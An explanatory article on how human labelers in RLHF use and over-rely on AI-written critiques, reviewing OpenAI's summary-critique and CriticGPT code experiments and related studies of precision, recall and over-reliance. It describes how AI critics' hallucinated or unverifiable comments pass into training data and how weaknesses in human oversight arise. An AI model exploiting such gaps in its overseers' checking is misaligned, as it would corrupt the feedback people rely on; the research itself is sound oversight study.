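# How human labelers use and over-rely on AI-written critiques

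## What labelers do and how an AI critic helps them

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called labelers, to judge answers from language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT. Papers also call these people "contractors", "annotators" or "raters". A labeler reads a question and one or more answers, then records which answer is better or how good each one is. These records become training data.

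Some companies now give labelers a critique to read alongside the answer. Another language model, the critic, writes the critique, which lists possible problems in the answer. Critiques are meant to help labelers notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. But critics make mistakes too, and a labeler may repeat a critic's claim without checking it, or without being able to. Most of the direct evidence on labelers comes from two OpenAI experiments, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024, with models far weaker than those of 2026.

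### How a judgement trains a model

The standard method for training a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably answers questions. Then, for each of many prompts, they sample several answers from the model, which differ because the sampling is partly random, and a labeler compares them. A labeler can rate a single answer from 1 to 5, but it is more common to compare two answers on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some teams use an eight-point scale, because an even number of points rules out ties. Before training, developers usually reduce the rating to a preference label, which records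 only that one answer beat the other.

Next they train a reward model to predict those labels. It takes in any piece of text and outputs one number, a score. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that the labeler prefers A. The chance rises to about 73% if A's score is 1 higher and about 88% if it is 2 higher. Training on each label adjusts the two scores to raise the predicted probability of the answer the labeler chose. Finally, the developers have the main model answer many prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and train the main model to give high-scoring answers more often. At this stage, the labelers influence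 the main model only through the reward model.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a preference label carries at most about one bit of information, however long the labeler thought about it. The label is also relative, and as Lambert notes, the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Suppose answer A has a clean layout and a serious bug, while answer B is plain and works. A labeler who misses the bug will probably choose A, and the label will push up the scores of answers like A, with nothing in the data to show that it was a mistake.

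Lambert says AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones as examples for models to imitate, but leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still have to establish the correct answers for tests.

### Why labelers miss flaws, and what a critic gives them

Labelers miss flaws because they are short of time, tired or unfamiliar with the subject, or because the flaws are hard to see. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check against the client's wishes. A tired labeler may fall back on a shortcut such as "longer is better". Someone who writes Python every day may never have used the library an answer depends on. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the report on the code experiment, puts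 short reviews first among the reasons its labelers missed bugs, missing domain knowledge second, and the difficulty of the bugs third.

As ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle and harder for labelers to spot, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

A critic reads a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer. For summaries, it also needs the text being summarized. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which reports the summary experiment, gives a typical example. The request was to summarize a story's setting, and the answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The story names "Minecraft Steve", and the critic responded in one sentence that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The code critic that McAleese and colleagues trained quotes pieces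 of the answer and comments on each, so one critique usually contains several comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer that can also open the rest of the project and run the code.

Labelers also help train critics. Saunders and colleagues trained theirs to imitate critiques that labelers had written, and McAleese and colleagues trained theirs with RLHF on labelers' ratings of critiques. A critic can therefore tend to overlook or overrate the same things as those labelers.

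### When checking a flaw is easier than finding it

The case for critics rests on the assumption that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues give the example that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs." Someone who looks for a flaw in a 200-line program has to consider every line and the many ways it could go wrong, while someone who reads "line 40 divides by zero when the list is empty" has one line and one case to test. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check candidates can also find a solution by proposing candidates one after another and testing each, so the difference between finding and checking is the amount of searching required.

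*The Future of Facts* (2026) names two older ideas behind the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The first is the distinction psychologists draw between recall and recognition. It is harder to remember a name than to pick it out of a list. The second is the P versus NP problem in computer science, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to critiques in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They argue that judging a criticism of a mathematical proof should be easier than reviewing the proof from scratch, because the criticism has already picked out the key steps.

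OpenAI gives a short example of an AI critique. ChatGPT had been asked to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. Its code converted the requested path to its full form and checked whether the result started with "/safedir". The critic quoted this check and called it insecure because users could get around it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". It recommended using os.path.commonpath or a more robust method.

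A labeler can check the point about similar names in ten seconds with no special knowledge, because the text "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" starts with "/safedir" even though the file is in a different directory. The point about symlinks is harder to check. A symlink is a file that redirects to another location, so a symlink inside /safedir can lead out of it. To confirm that the answer has this weakness, the labeler must know that os.path.abspath, which the answer uses to build the full path, doesn't follow symlinks. The suggested fix is even harder to judge. Comparing whole directory names with os.path.commonpath solves the problem of similar names but not the problem of symlinks, because it too works only on the text of the path. The code would also need os.path.realpath to handle symlinks. A labeler who confirms the claim about names and accepts the rest without checking has endorsed a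 fix for only one of the two problems.

These functions belong to Python's standard library, which is well documented. But when a comment concerns a little-known package that the labeler has never used, the labeler has to look it up, run the code, or trust the critic. McAleese and colleagues warn that labelers may struggle to validate a critique that contains obscure claims.

The critique also misses a possible bug. The lines of code that OpenAI printed raise a FileAccessError, which is not a built-in Python error. Unless the rest of the answer defines it, the function would fail with a different error whenever it tried to block a file. A labeler who only checked the critic's claims would not find this problem. A critique can show that a flaw exists, but it gives no comparable evidence that the rest of the answer is sound.

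Critiques of summaries also vary in how easy they are to check. Saunders and colleagues publish a sample summary of what a news article reported about measures against the coronavirus, which ends with a sentence about a rise in hate crimes against Asians. A labeler can check the critic's comment "The last sentence is irrelevant" in seconds, using only the question and the summary. Another comment was that the article does not claim that a Navy ship was moving people away from coronavirus hotspots, as the summary seemed to suggest. The labeler accepted this comment. But to be certain that an article does not contain a statement, a person has to read all of it, or at least every passage about the ship, and by then has done much of the work the critique was meant to save. The labeler rejected a third comment, "This is inaccurate and should be omitted", which nobody could check because it was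 unclear what "this" referred to.

The assumption that a claim is easier to check than to produce is safest when the claim points to a particular place and a small test can settle it. The assumption is weaker when checking requires outside knowledge or a full reading, and matters of taste may have no exact check. *The Future of Facts* also cites work on tasks where models, contrary to the usual pattern, seem better at producing answers than at judging them.

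### What a labeler can do with each comment

- Keep it as the critic wrote it. The critic's claim now stands as the labeler's own.
- Edit it, for instance by cutting the advice about os.path.commonpath and keeping the point about similar names.
- Delete it.
- Add another comment about something the critic left out, such as the undefined error.
- Ignore it.

The effect of ignoring an AI critic's comment depends on how the form is designed. McAleese and colleagues gave labelers a form already filled in with the critic's comments, so a comment that the labeler never looked at stayed in. Saunders and colleagues listed the critic's comments with a "use" button that copied a comment into the form for editing, so a comment that the labeler never looked at was left out. Careless labelers therefore submit too many comments with the first design and too few with the second.

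In ordinary RLHF, comments are only a step toward a score or preference label, and an AI critic's comment can affect that result even if the labeler writes nothing down. A labeler who half believes a false claim about an answer may mark the answer a little lower.

### Precision and recall of a critique

A critique can include problems that do not exist or leave out problems that do. Its precision is the share of its comments that are right, and its recall is the share of the answer's real flaws that it includes.

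If an answer has five real flaws and a critic writes eight comments, four of which describe real flaws, the critic's precision is 4 out of 8, or 50%, and its recall is 4 out of 5, or 80%. A more cautious critic that writes two comments, both right, has 100% precision but only 40% recall. Suppose a labeler edits the eight-comment critique by deleting three false comments, deleting one true comment by mistake, and adding the flaw that the critic missed. Four of the five remaining comments are right, so precision rises to 80% and recall stays at 80%. If the labeler leaves the critique unchanged, precision stays at 50%.

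Some comments in a critique are nitpicks, which describe a real but trivial flaw, and researchers have to choose whether to count them as correct. Hallucinated problems, which don't exist in the answer, are always wrong. Researchers also can't compute true recall, because nobody knows how many flaws a real answer contains. Instead, they use reference bugs, which are flaws they know about in advance because a person inserted them or has already found them. They can also ask labelers to rate a critique's comprehensiveness, meaning whether it includes every clear and severe problem.

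How much precision to give up for recall depends on what a false comment costs the reader. Trębacz and colleagues weigh what a comment saves a software developer against what it costs. Let $p$ be the chance that the comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves if it is right, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the damage if it is a false alarm. The comment is then worth

$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being right and takes ten minutes to check. It would save an hour if right and waste another five minutes if wrong. The expected gain is 42 − 10 − 1.5 minutes, or about half an hour. If the comment is about a typo and would save only two minutes, the sum is 1.4 − 10 − 1.5, a loss of about ten minutes, even though the comment is probably right. For this reason the OpenAI reviewer favours precision when people read its comments, while automated checks during training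 can tolerate more false alarms. Labelers fall between these cases because they are people but their output is training data. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they did not know which balance would be best for RLHF.

### Relying too much or too little

The formula also helps explain why a labeler might not check, since the labeler makes the effort and the company gets most of the benefit. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) review earlier research on people working with AI assistants and describe excessive trust as often a rational trade-off between effort and gain.

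Over-reliance means doing worse with the AI's help than without it on the items where the AI is wrong. A critique that reports a hallucinated bug does harm if it leads a labeler to mark down a sound answer they would have judged correctly alone, but not if they would have marked it down anyway. Measuring over-reliance therefore requires a record of how people do unaided. Under-reliance means still getting an item wrong when the AI's help on it was right, for example by deleting the AI's true comment about an unfamiliar library.

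Neither term covers everything that can go wrong. A labeler who accepts every comment without reading it will appear to do well on the items where the critic is right. A lack of comments can also mislead people. Trębacz and colleagues worry that software teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Researchers judge whether critiques help by comparing people and critics in three ways. A made-up example with 100 answers shows why they need all three. The critic judges 80 answers correctly and 20 incorrectly. A labeler working alone is right on 70% of the answers in each group. The team is the labeler working with the critic's output.

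| Correct judgements | Critic right (80 answers) | Critic wrong (20 answers) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Critic alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Team | 72 | 8 | 80 |

Comparing the team with the labeler alone shows whether the critic helps. Here it does, because the team judges 80 answers correctly and the labeler alone judges 70. Comparing the team with the critic alone shows whether the labeler adds anything. Here both score 80, so the company could have used the critic alone without losing accuracy. Jain and colleagues use the term "complementary team performance" only for a team that beats both the person and the AI. The remaining comparison, between answers where the critic is right and answers where it is wrong, shows two problems that the overall gain of ten points hides. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) makes this comparison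 by sorting test items according to whether the AI answered them correctly. On the 20 answers where the critic is wrong, the labeler falls from 14 correct judgements to 8, which is over-reliance. On the 80 where the critic is right, the team still gets 8 wrong, which is under-reliance.

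## Experiments on summaries: do labelers find more flaws?

In the summary experiment, which OpenAI published in June 2022, Saunders and colleagues counted the flaws that labelers found with and without a critic's comments. They did not count the flaws the critic would have found alone on the same summaries, so the results can show whether a critic helps labelers, but not whether labelers with a critic find more flaws than the critic would.

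### How the experiment worked

Each task consisted of a text, a question about one aspect of it, and an answer of up to a paragraph. One question, for example, was what an article says about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The researchers call this topic-based summarization. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. They were between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers chose long texts because they expected help to make more difference with them.

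Each question had three answers. The model that served as the critic wrote one, and a labeler wrote an honest one and then a misleading one. OpenAI wanted the misleading answers to be clearly wrong but take time to catch. For instance, they could contradict something the text only implies or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook.

Six labelers worked on each question, and each saw one answer, with or without the critic's comments, so that together they covered all six combinations. Nobody judged a text they had seen before. Labelers were told to write as many different critiques as possible, reading only as much of the text as they needed to, and to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They had no time limit. For each critique, they also recorded a severity, from minor to critical, and a category, such as accuracy or coverage (whether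 the summary leaves out something relevant).

The critic wrote eight comments for each answer. The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by "helpfulness score", the model's own estimate of the chance that a labeler would call the comment valid and helpful. Labelers who got help saw both the comments and their scores. The list often held fewer than eight distinct ideas. In one published sample, made in a similar way, four of the eight comments asked for the names of the same couple's children. The researchers also made the critic produce comments when an answer had nothing wrong with it, so labelers could not take the presence of comments as a sign of a flaw.

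### More critiques, most of them the critic's

Labelers with help submitted about 50% more critiques than unaided labelers, and the number rose for all three kinds of answer. For every ten critiques that unaided labelers wrote, labelers with help submitted about fifteen, of which they took roughly ten from the critic with the "use" button and wrote five themselves. They therefore wrote about half as many critiques of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, since nobody needs to retype a flaw that is already on the list, but the experiment cannot show how much of it came from labelers searching less.

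Labelers edited only 15.3% of the comments they used. In one published example of a useful edit, the question was about a woman in an elevator and an old man, and the critic commented that the answer left out that she knows him as William and that he is a con artist. The answer did mention his scams. The labeler kept the point about the name and replaced the rest. For the roughly 85% of comments used unchanged, the data don't show whether labelers checked them and agreed or just clicked.

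Labelers still passed over most of the model's critiques, since they submitted a little over one per answer. They also didn't always follow the model's helpfulness scores. OpenAI published ten questions chosen at random from those where every labeler with help had used at least one of the model's critiques. In three of the ten, a labeler used a critique that the model had rated less than 10% likely to be helpful.

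The help didn't appreciably change how long labelers took. Those who wrote more critiques took longer, by about a minute for each one.

With help, critiques of every severity and category became more common, but minor ones increased most, and complaints about coverage increased more than complaints about accuracy. The Treasury question is an example of a smaller flaw. An unaided labeler found nothing wrong with the model's answer. A labeler with help used a comment that the answer should have said the Treasury is the government's finance department, which isn't really one of its responsibilities. This labeler graded the flaw "medium", the second-lowest of four grades. The labelers whose judgement is in question assigned the severity grades, so the smaller rise in "major" and "critical" flaws is only as reliable as their grading. Labelers with help also rated the answers lower.

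Earlier in the project, the researchers had compared lists of four and eight comments:

| Comments shown | Critiques found per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

The first four comments added 0.32 critiques per answer, and the next four added nearly as many (0.25). Labelers with eight comments spent no more time than labelers with none, so they averaged less than five minutes per critique instead of more than eight. Labelers with four comments may have been slightly faster, but the half-minute difference is about as large as its margin of error. A longer list gives labelers more real flaws to pick up but also more chances to accept false ones, and this comparison counted critiques without separating the two.

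### Were the extra flaws real?

Saunders and colleagues raised this problem themselves and used the misleading answers to address it. Each labeler who wrote a misleading answer also wrote down the intended flaw or flaws, usually just one. The same labeler later read other labelers' critiques, noted which ones covered an intended flaw, and judged whether each of the remaining critiques was valid.

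Labelers with help found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided labelers. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error. Help very probably made a difference, but how much is uncertain.

In one case, a misleading answer said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents crimes by "the judges and ministry staff", although the text gives the ministry no power over judges. The unaided labeler didn't mention the judges and wrote only that the answer left out other duties of the ministry and of the Prosecutor's Office, which the question also covered. The labeler with help submitted a comment that the ministry is not responsible for preventing crimes by judges and ministry staff, and didn't edit it. The comment was right about the judges, where the error had been planted, but probably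 wrong about the staff, because the honest answer mentions them too.

Unaided labelers had been told to be thorough and still missed almost three quarters of the planted flaws. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) offer a likely reason, which is that people judge a summary by its overall impression. They studied four public collections of summaries that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues had five language models check every sentence. An average over the sentences fitted the human labels better than the strict rule did for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. Between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the collection, contained at least one sentence that each model objected to, though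 not always the same one. When a person reread a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged, 61 were unfaithful, and the other 17 flags were wrong or could not be settled.

A critic that comments on particular sentences should help with this habit, and the rise from 27% to 45% fits that. But labelers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, which may be partly because the critic never mentioned them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at writing a comment that identified the flaw. The gap did not shrink in the larger models of the time.

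The author of each misleading answer considered 71% of the critiques from labelers with help valid, against 73% of those from unaided labelers. Saunders and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that help didn't mislead people much. The number of valid critiques per answer rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Dividing the valid critiques by their share gives the total, and subtracting gives the number of invalid ones:

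$$\text{without help: } \frac{0.62}{0.73} \approx 0.85, \quad 0.85 - 0.62 = 0.23$$

$$\text{with help: } \frac{0.96}{0.71} \approx 1.35, \quad 1.35 - 0.96 = 0.39$$

For every 100 misleading answers, the critic's help added about 34 valid critiques and 16 invalid ones. The number of invalid critiques rose by around 70%, but their share of the total barely changed, so labelers' precision was about the same with and without the critic. They filtered the critic's comments about as well as their own ideas, but this doesn't mean they filtered out the false ones. A company that trains on the critiques, or on ratings that depend on them, gets more correct complaints and more false ones.

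There are reasons to be cautious about these figures, and they could push the figures in different directions. The person who wrote each answer decided alone which critiques of it were valid. These writers knew the text well and knew which flaws they had planted, but they were judging complaints about their own work. They were also OpenAI labelers, and the labelers' critiques had trained the critic, so a complaint that this group tends to make too readily could pass at every stage. Saunders and colleagues say outright that the task has no objective standard. When labelers compared critiques to decide which was more helpful, they agreed only about 75% of the time.

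The check also used only answers that were flawed on purpose, so the critic always had a real flaw to find. When a summary is sound, any criticism a labeler accepts is a nitpick or a false claim, and AI help could do the most harm on those summaries. The check doesn't show how often labelers would accept false comments on sound answers.

Unaided labelers also invent flaws, and the 27% of their critiques that the authors called invalid is not unusually high. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short highlights that had to match a longer description. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. Experts reviewed 20 marked passages for each type of error and found no error in slightly over half of them.

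Help may also have done little to help labelers find flaws that the author hadn't thought of. Labelers with help found 0.24 valid and novel critiques per answer, compared with 0.18 for unaided labelers, a difference smaller than its standard error. The task was also fairly easy, since OpenAI estimates that people need about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that a good result here might not carry over to harder tasks.

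### Freelancers with a list from GPT-4

The closest later test used harder material and a stronger model. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 short stories by amateur writers on Reddit and had three AI models summarize each one, producing 96 summaries. GPT-4 then listed possible inconsistencies between each summary and its story. Three freelancers briefly explained in writing why they agreed or disagreed with each item, then marked the summary as faithful or not. Three other freelancers had judged the summaries sentence by sentence without AI help, and three of the researchers had also judged them and discussed their disagreements.

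The researchers pooled the errors from all three methods. They accepted every error that the unaided freelancers and the researchers had found, and threw out the false ones from the freelancers with GPT-4's list. That left 60 flawed summaries and 36 sound ones. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Who judged | Flawed summaries caught (of 60) | Sound summaries wrongly marked (of 36) | Correct overall (of 96) |
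|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers alone | 35 | 0 | 71 |
| Researchers | 43 | 0 | 79 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's list | 50 | 15 | 71 |

The list helped freelancers catch 15 more flawed summaries than unaided freelancers did, and 7 more than the researchers. But it also led them to reject 15 sound ones, so they judged the same number of summaries correctly overall as the unaided freelancers. The zeros in the table make the other two methods look better than they were, because the researchers counted everything those methods found as a real error. The two groups of freelancers also did slightly different jobs, since one judged sentences and the other judged whole summaries. Still, 15 wrong rejections out of 36 is a lot, and Subbiah and colleagues write that labelers were "highly influenced by the model suggestions".

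One false suggestion shows how this happens. In the story, a woman curses the narrator's father, "with me as the vessel". The summary calls the narrator, Hope, a victim of the curse. GPT-4 listed this as an inconsistency, and the freelancers agreed, because the father was technically the target. But the narrator also says that the woman "cursed me to this life", so the summary was right. Anyone who checked the sentence about the father would have found support for GPT-4's claim, and only the other sentence shows that it's wrong. The freelancers rejected the two other false claims in the same list.

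These freelancers had to write a reason for every suggestion they accepted, whereas labelers in Saunders and colleagues' experiment only had to click. Writing a reason evidently didn't prevent errors of this kind, but the study had no group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether errors would have been more common without it.

In six summaries, the list from GPT-4 did turn up real errors that both other groups missed. In one of the stories, a woman flirts with a man who says he has a husband, and the husband then calls her "Karen", but the summary attributes the remark to the first man. Errors like this are easy to miss but obvious once pointed out, and for these the list was more useful than a careful reading by three researchers. Subbiah and colleagues recommend the method for finding as many errors as possible, provided someone else then removes the false ones.

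### Highlights instead of critiques

A critique makes a claim that a labeler can dispute. Some researchers have instead tried a program that only marks the passages a labeler should look at.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a model called FactCC to judge whether a sentence from a summary is consistent with a news article. One version also highlights the part of the article that should support the sentence, and the words in the sentence that look wrong. The researchers had three crowd workers judge each of 100 sentences, half of them consistent and half not. With highlights, the average time fell from 225 to 178 seconds, or 21%. Agreement between workers was poor both times, but it rose from 0.16 to 0.25 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper reports this as a 38%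 increase, but relative to the starting value it's about 61%.

The comparison doesn't show whether workers became more accurate, and higher agreement is weak evidence that they did. Three people who see the same words marked in red may all call them an error because of the marking. The model version that produced the highlights was right about 73% of the time on a test that weighted consistent and inconsistent sentences equally, so some of the marks must have been misleading. The workers had instructions to treat highlights only as suggestions, but Kryściński and colleagues acknowledge that the marks could have biased them.

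A shared cue had this effect in a larger experiment on a different kind of labeling. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labeled texts for subjective qualities, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made those workers more confident but no faster, and moved their labels toward the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these labels, its score on some categories was up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than against labels from people who saw no suggestions. Checking an AI critic against labels that the critic helped to produce could inflate its score in the same way.

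Highlights helped OpenAI's labelers less. Saunders and colleagues retrained their critic to add supporting quotes to its comments, which the program highlighted when a labeler clicked on a comment. Labelers saved a little under a minute but found no more flaws. Highlighting the longest string of words shared by the comment and the text saved nearly as much time, so the trained quotes added little.

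Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, tested highlights on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They took 100 short pieces of human-written summaries and planted an error in half of them. Labelers then judged whether the story supported each piece. Some saw no highlights, some saw story sentences picked by a program, and some saw sentences the researchers had picked by hand. Accuracy on these planted errors was 93% without highlights, which left little room for improvement, and 92% with either kind. Agreement was slightly lower with highlights, at 0.64 and 0.63, than without them, at 0.71. The program's highlights did speed up the first five judgements of a summary, from a median of 116 seconds to 85. After that labelers knew the story, and over the whole task they were a little slower with the program's highlights than with none.

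Krishna and colleagues also asked five labelers what they thought of the highlights they had used on AI-written summaries. Four found them useful only sometimes, mainly when a summary was correct and stayed close to the source's wording. Highlights were less useful when the source didn't support a claim in the summary, because there was no supporting sentence to mark and the labeler had to search the text before deciding that the claim was wrong. Krishna and colleagues advise labelers to read the whole source, because relying only on highlights could bias their judgement.

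## Experiments on code: labelers who start from a critic's draft

Unlike the summary experiment, OpenAI's June 2024 code experiment could show whether labelers with a critic do better than the critic alone. McAleese and colleagues scored critiques from labelers alone, the critic alone, and teams of labelers and the critic. Teams left out fewer serious problems than labelers alone, but no fewer than the critic alone. Teams' critiques contained more false or trivial problems than those of labelers alone, but fewer than the critic's.

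### Natural and inserted bugs

The researchers took questions and answers from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. They selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. Answers in the training set were short, averaging 300 to 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines, and none involved more than one file.

Every answer in the evaluation contained at least one reference bug. Some were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a labeler had caught during ordinary work, scoring the answer low and describing a clear problem. For the others, OpenAI paid labelers to add a subtle error to ChatGPT's code and then write an explanation of it, as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work.

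One function was supposed to return a list of n separate empty lists. ChatGPT had correctly written `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and the labeler inserted a bug by changing it to `[[]] * n`. The new version looks equivalent but puts the same list in all n places, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

To make the inserted bugs hard to find, the researchers gave these labelers a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but they say it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for critics and for themselves.

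Both sets of bugs could distort the results. The inserted bugs are more severe and harder to catch, but people invented them, so they may not resemble the mistakes ChatGPT makes. The natural bugs are real mistakes, but the set includes only those that an unaided labeler had already found, which probably makes unaided labelers look better than they are.

### Writing and grading the critiques

The labelers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, compared with about six minutes per answer in the summary experiment. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline tasks. They declined 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

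In the teams, the labeler started from a form pre-filled with the critic's comments.

Other labelers from the same pool then graded the critiques. Each grader saw a description of the reference bug and four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. The grader scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the reference bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a "fake problem", how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the others. On most of these questions, a 4 meant "I'm unsure". Graders also had to explain their scores, and more experienced labelers rechecked a sample of the work. Nobody graded their own critiques. When labelers did so during training, they usually gave higher scores than independent graders did.

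The researchers mostly compared scores within each set of four critiques, because people are more consistent when comparing things side by side than when scoring them on separate occasions. If one critique got a 5 for comprehensiveness and another got a 3, the first won that comparison. A tie counted as half a win for each.

### Training CriticGPT

The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, starting from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT. For most of the training data, the labeler who had just inserted a bug ranked three AI-written critiques of the altered code along with a fourth based on their own description of the bug. OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model. Because labelers knew the inserted bug, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse. By a rough extrapolation, a model with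 ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. But CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

### The team against the critic alone

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, both caught many more inserted bugs than the labelers did. On code with inserted bugs, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided labelers more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues note that some people could surely do better than the models, but they consider these labelers representative of the experienced ones who produce OpenAI's training data.

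On natural bugs, the critic's lead was smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often graders preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone over labeler alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Team over labeler alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
| Critic alone over ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

These intervals are about half as wide as the 95% intervals most studies report. At 95%, the team's range would be roughly 56% to 65%, so its lead over unaided labelers is very unlikely to be chance. But graders preferred the critic alone over unaided labelers about as often. The researchers analysed comparisons with Elo scores, a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Applied to the first two rows, that formula predicts that graders would choose the critic's critique over the team's only about 52% of the time.

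Labelers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote comprehensive critiques much more often than unaided labelers, on both inserted and natural bugs, but no more often than CriticGPT alone. Unaided labelers had by far the fewest hallucinated problems and nitpicks, followed by labelers using the draft, CriticGPT alone, and ordinary ChatGPT. Starting from the draft therefore made labelers more thorough but less accurate, and their edits improved the draft's accuracy without making it more thorough.

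People often misreport this result. Business Today (2024) wrote that teams "identified fewer false positives compared to those working alone", which is backwards if "those" means people. The 60% preference rate means that if graders saw 100 pairs of critiques, one from a team and one from an unaided labeler, they would prefer the team's about 60 times, compared with 50 by chance. It doesn't measure how many more bugs the team found, but heise online's *CriticGPT* turned it into a claim that people with the tool perform "60 percent better". Teams beat CriticGPT only at avoiding nitpicks and hallucinations, though McAleese and colleagues' introduction makes it sound as if they also wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT. It says teams go beyond what the models can do alone "by writing more comprehensive critiques while simultaneously better avoiding nitpicks and hallucinations".

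### What labelers did with the draft

McAleese and colleagues counted how labelers changed the drafts. Labelers often left comments unchanged or deleted them, reworded them less often, and seldom added new ones.

Teams were no more comprehensive than the critic because labelers rarely added comments, which was the only way to catch a bug the critic had missed. Labelers may also have deleted some correct comments. Those with a draft may have searched the code less than they would have without one, as may have happened in the summary experiment. However, the researchers published only one median time for writing a critique, not a separate one for labelers who had a draft.

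Deleting a comment takes a decision, so the deletions show that labelers read at least some of the draft critically.

Deleting comments at random would also reduce false problems, so the drop doesn't prove that labelers could recognize them. Suppose a critique has four comments, each with a 15% chance of being false or trivial. About 48% of such critiques will contain at least one bad comment. If labelers delete one comment from each critique without reading any, that falls to about 39%. To find out whether labelers did better than this, the researchers needed to compare teams with a critic that wrote shorter critiques.

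### Changing the length of a critique

They could do this because they had a way to make the critic write more or fewer comments without retraining it, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works in five steps:

1. The program begins the critique with the characters that open a quotation, which forces the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four different versions.
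2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the marker that ends each of the two critiques, along with any closing paragraph that doesn't quote the code, such as "These issues must be addressed". It then opens another quotation, so the critic has to find something else to comment on. The critic writes four continuations of each critique, which makes eight.
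4. The program scores these, keeps the best two and continues them in the same way, until it has done four rounds. The rounds produce 4, 8, 8 and 8 critiques, or 28 in total.
5. From all 28, the program chooses the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \text{length bonus} \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

The length bonus determines how much the program favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a score of 1.0, and another quotes five and has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

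The researchers tried four sizes of bonus, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four or five quoted passages. The results for CriticGPT alone in the previous section, and the drafts given to labelers, come from the setting that averaged four. The search relies on the reward model to keep false claims out, but the reward model learned from labelers' rankings and doesn't run the code. A false comment that labelers tend to find convincing could therefore get a high score and survive all four rounds.

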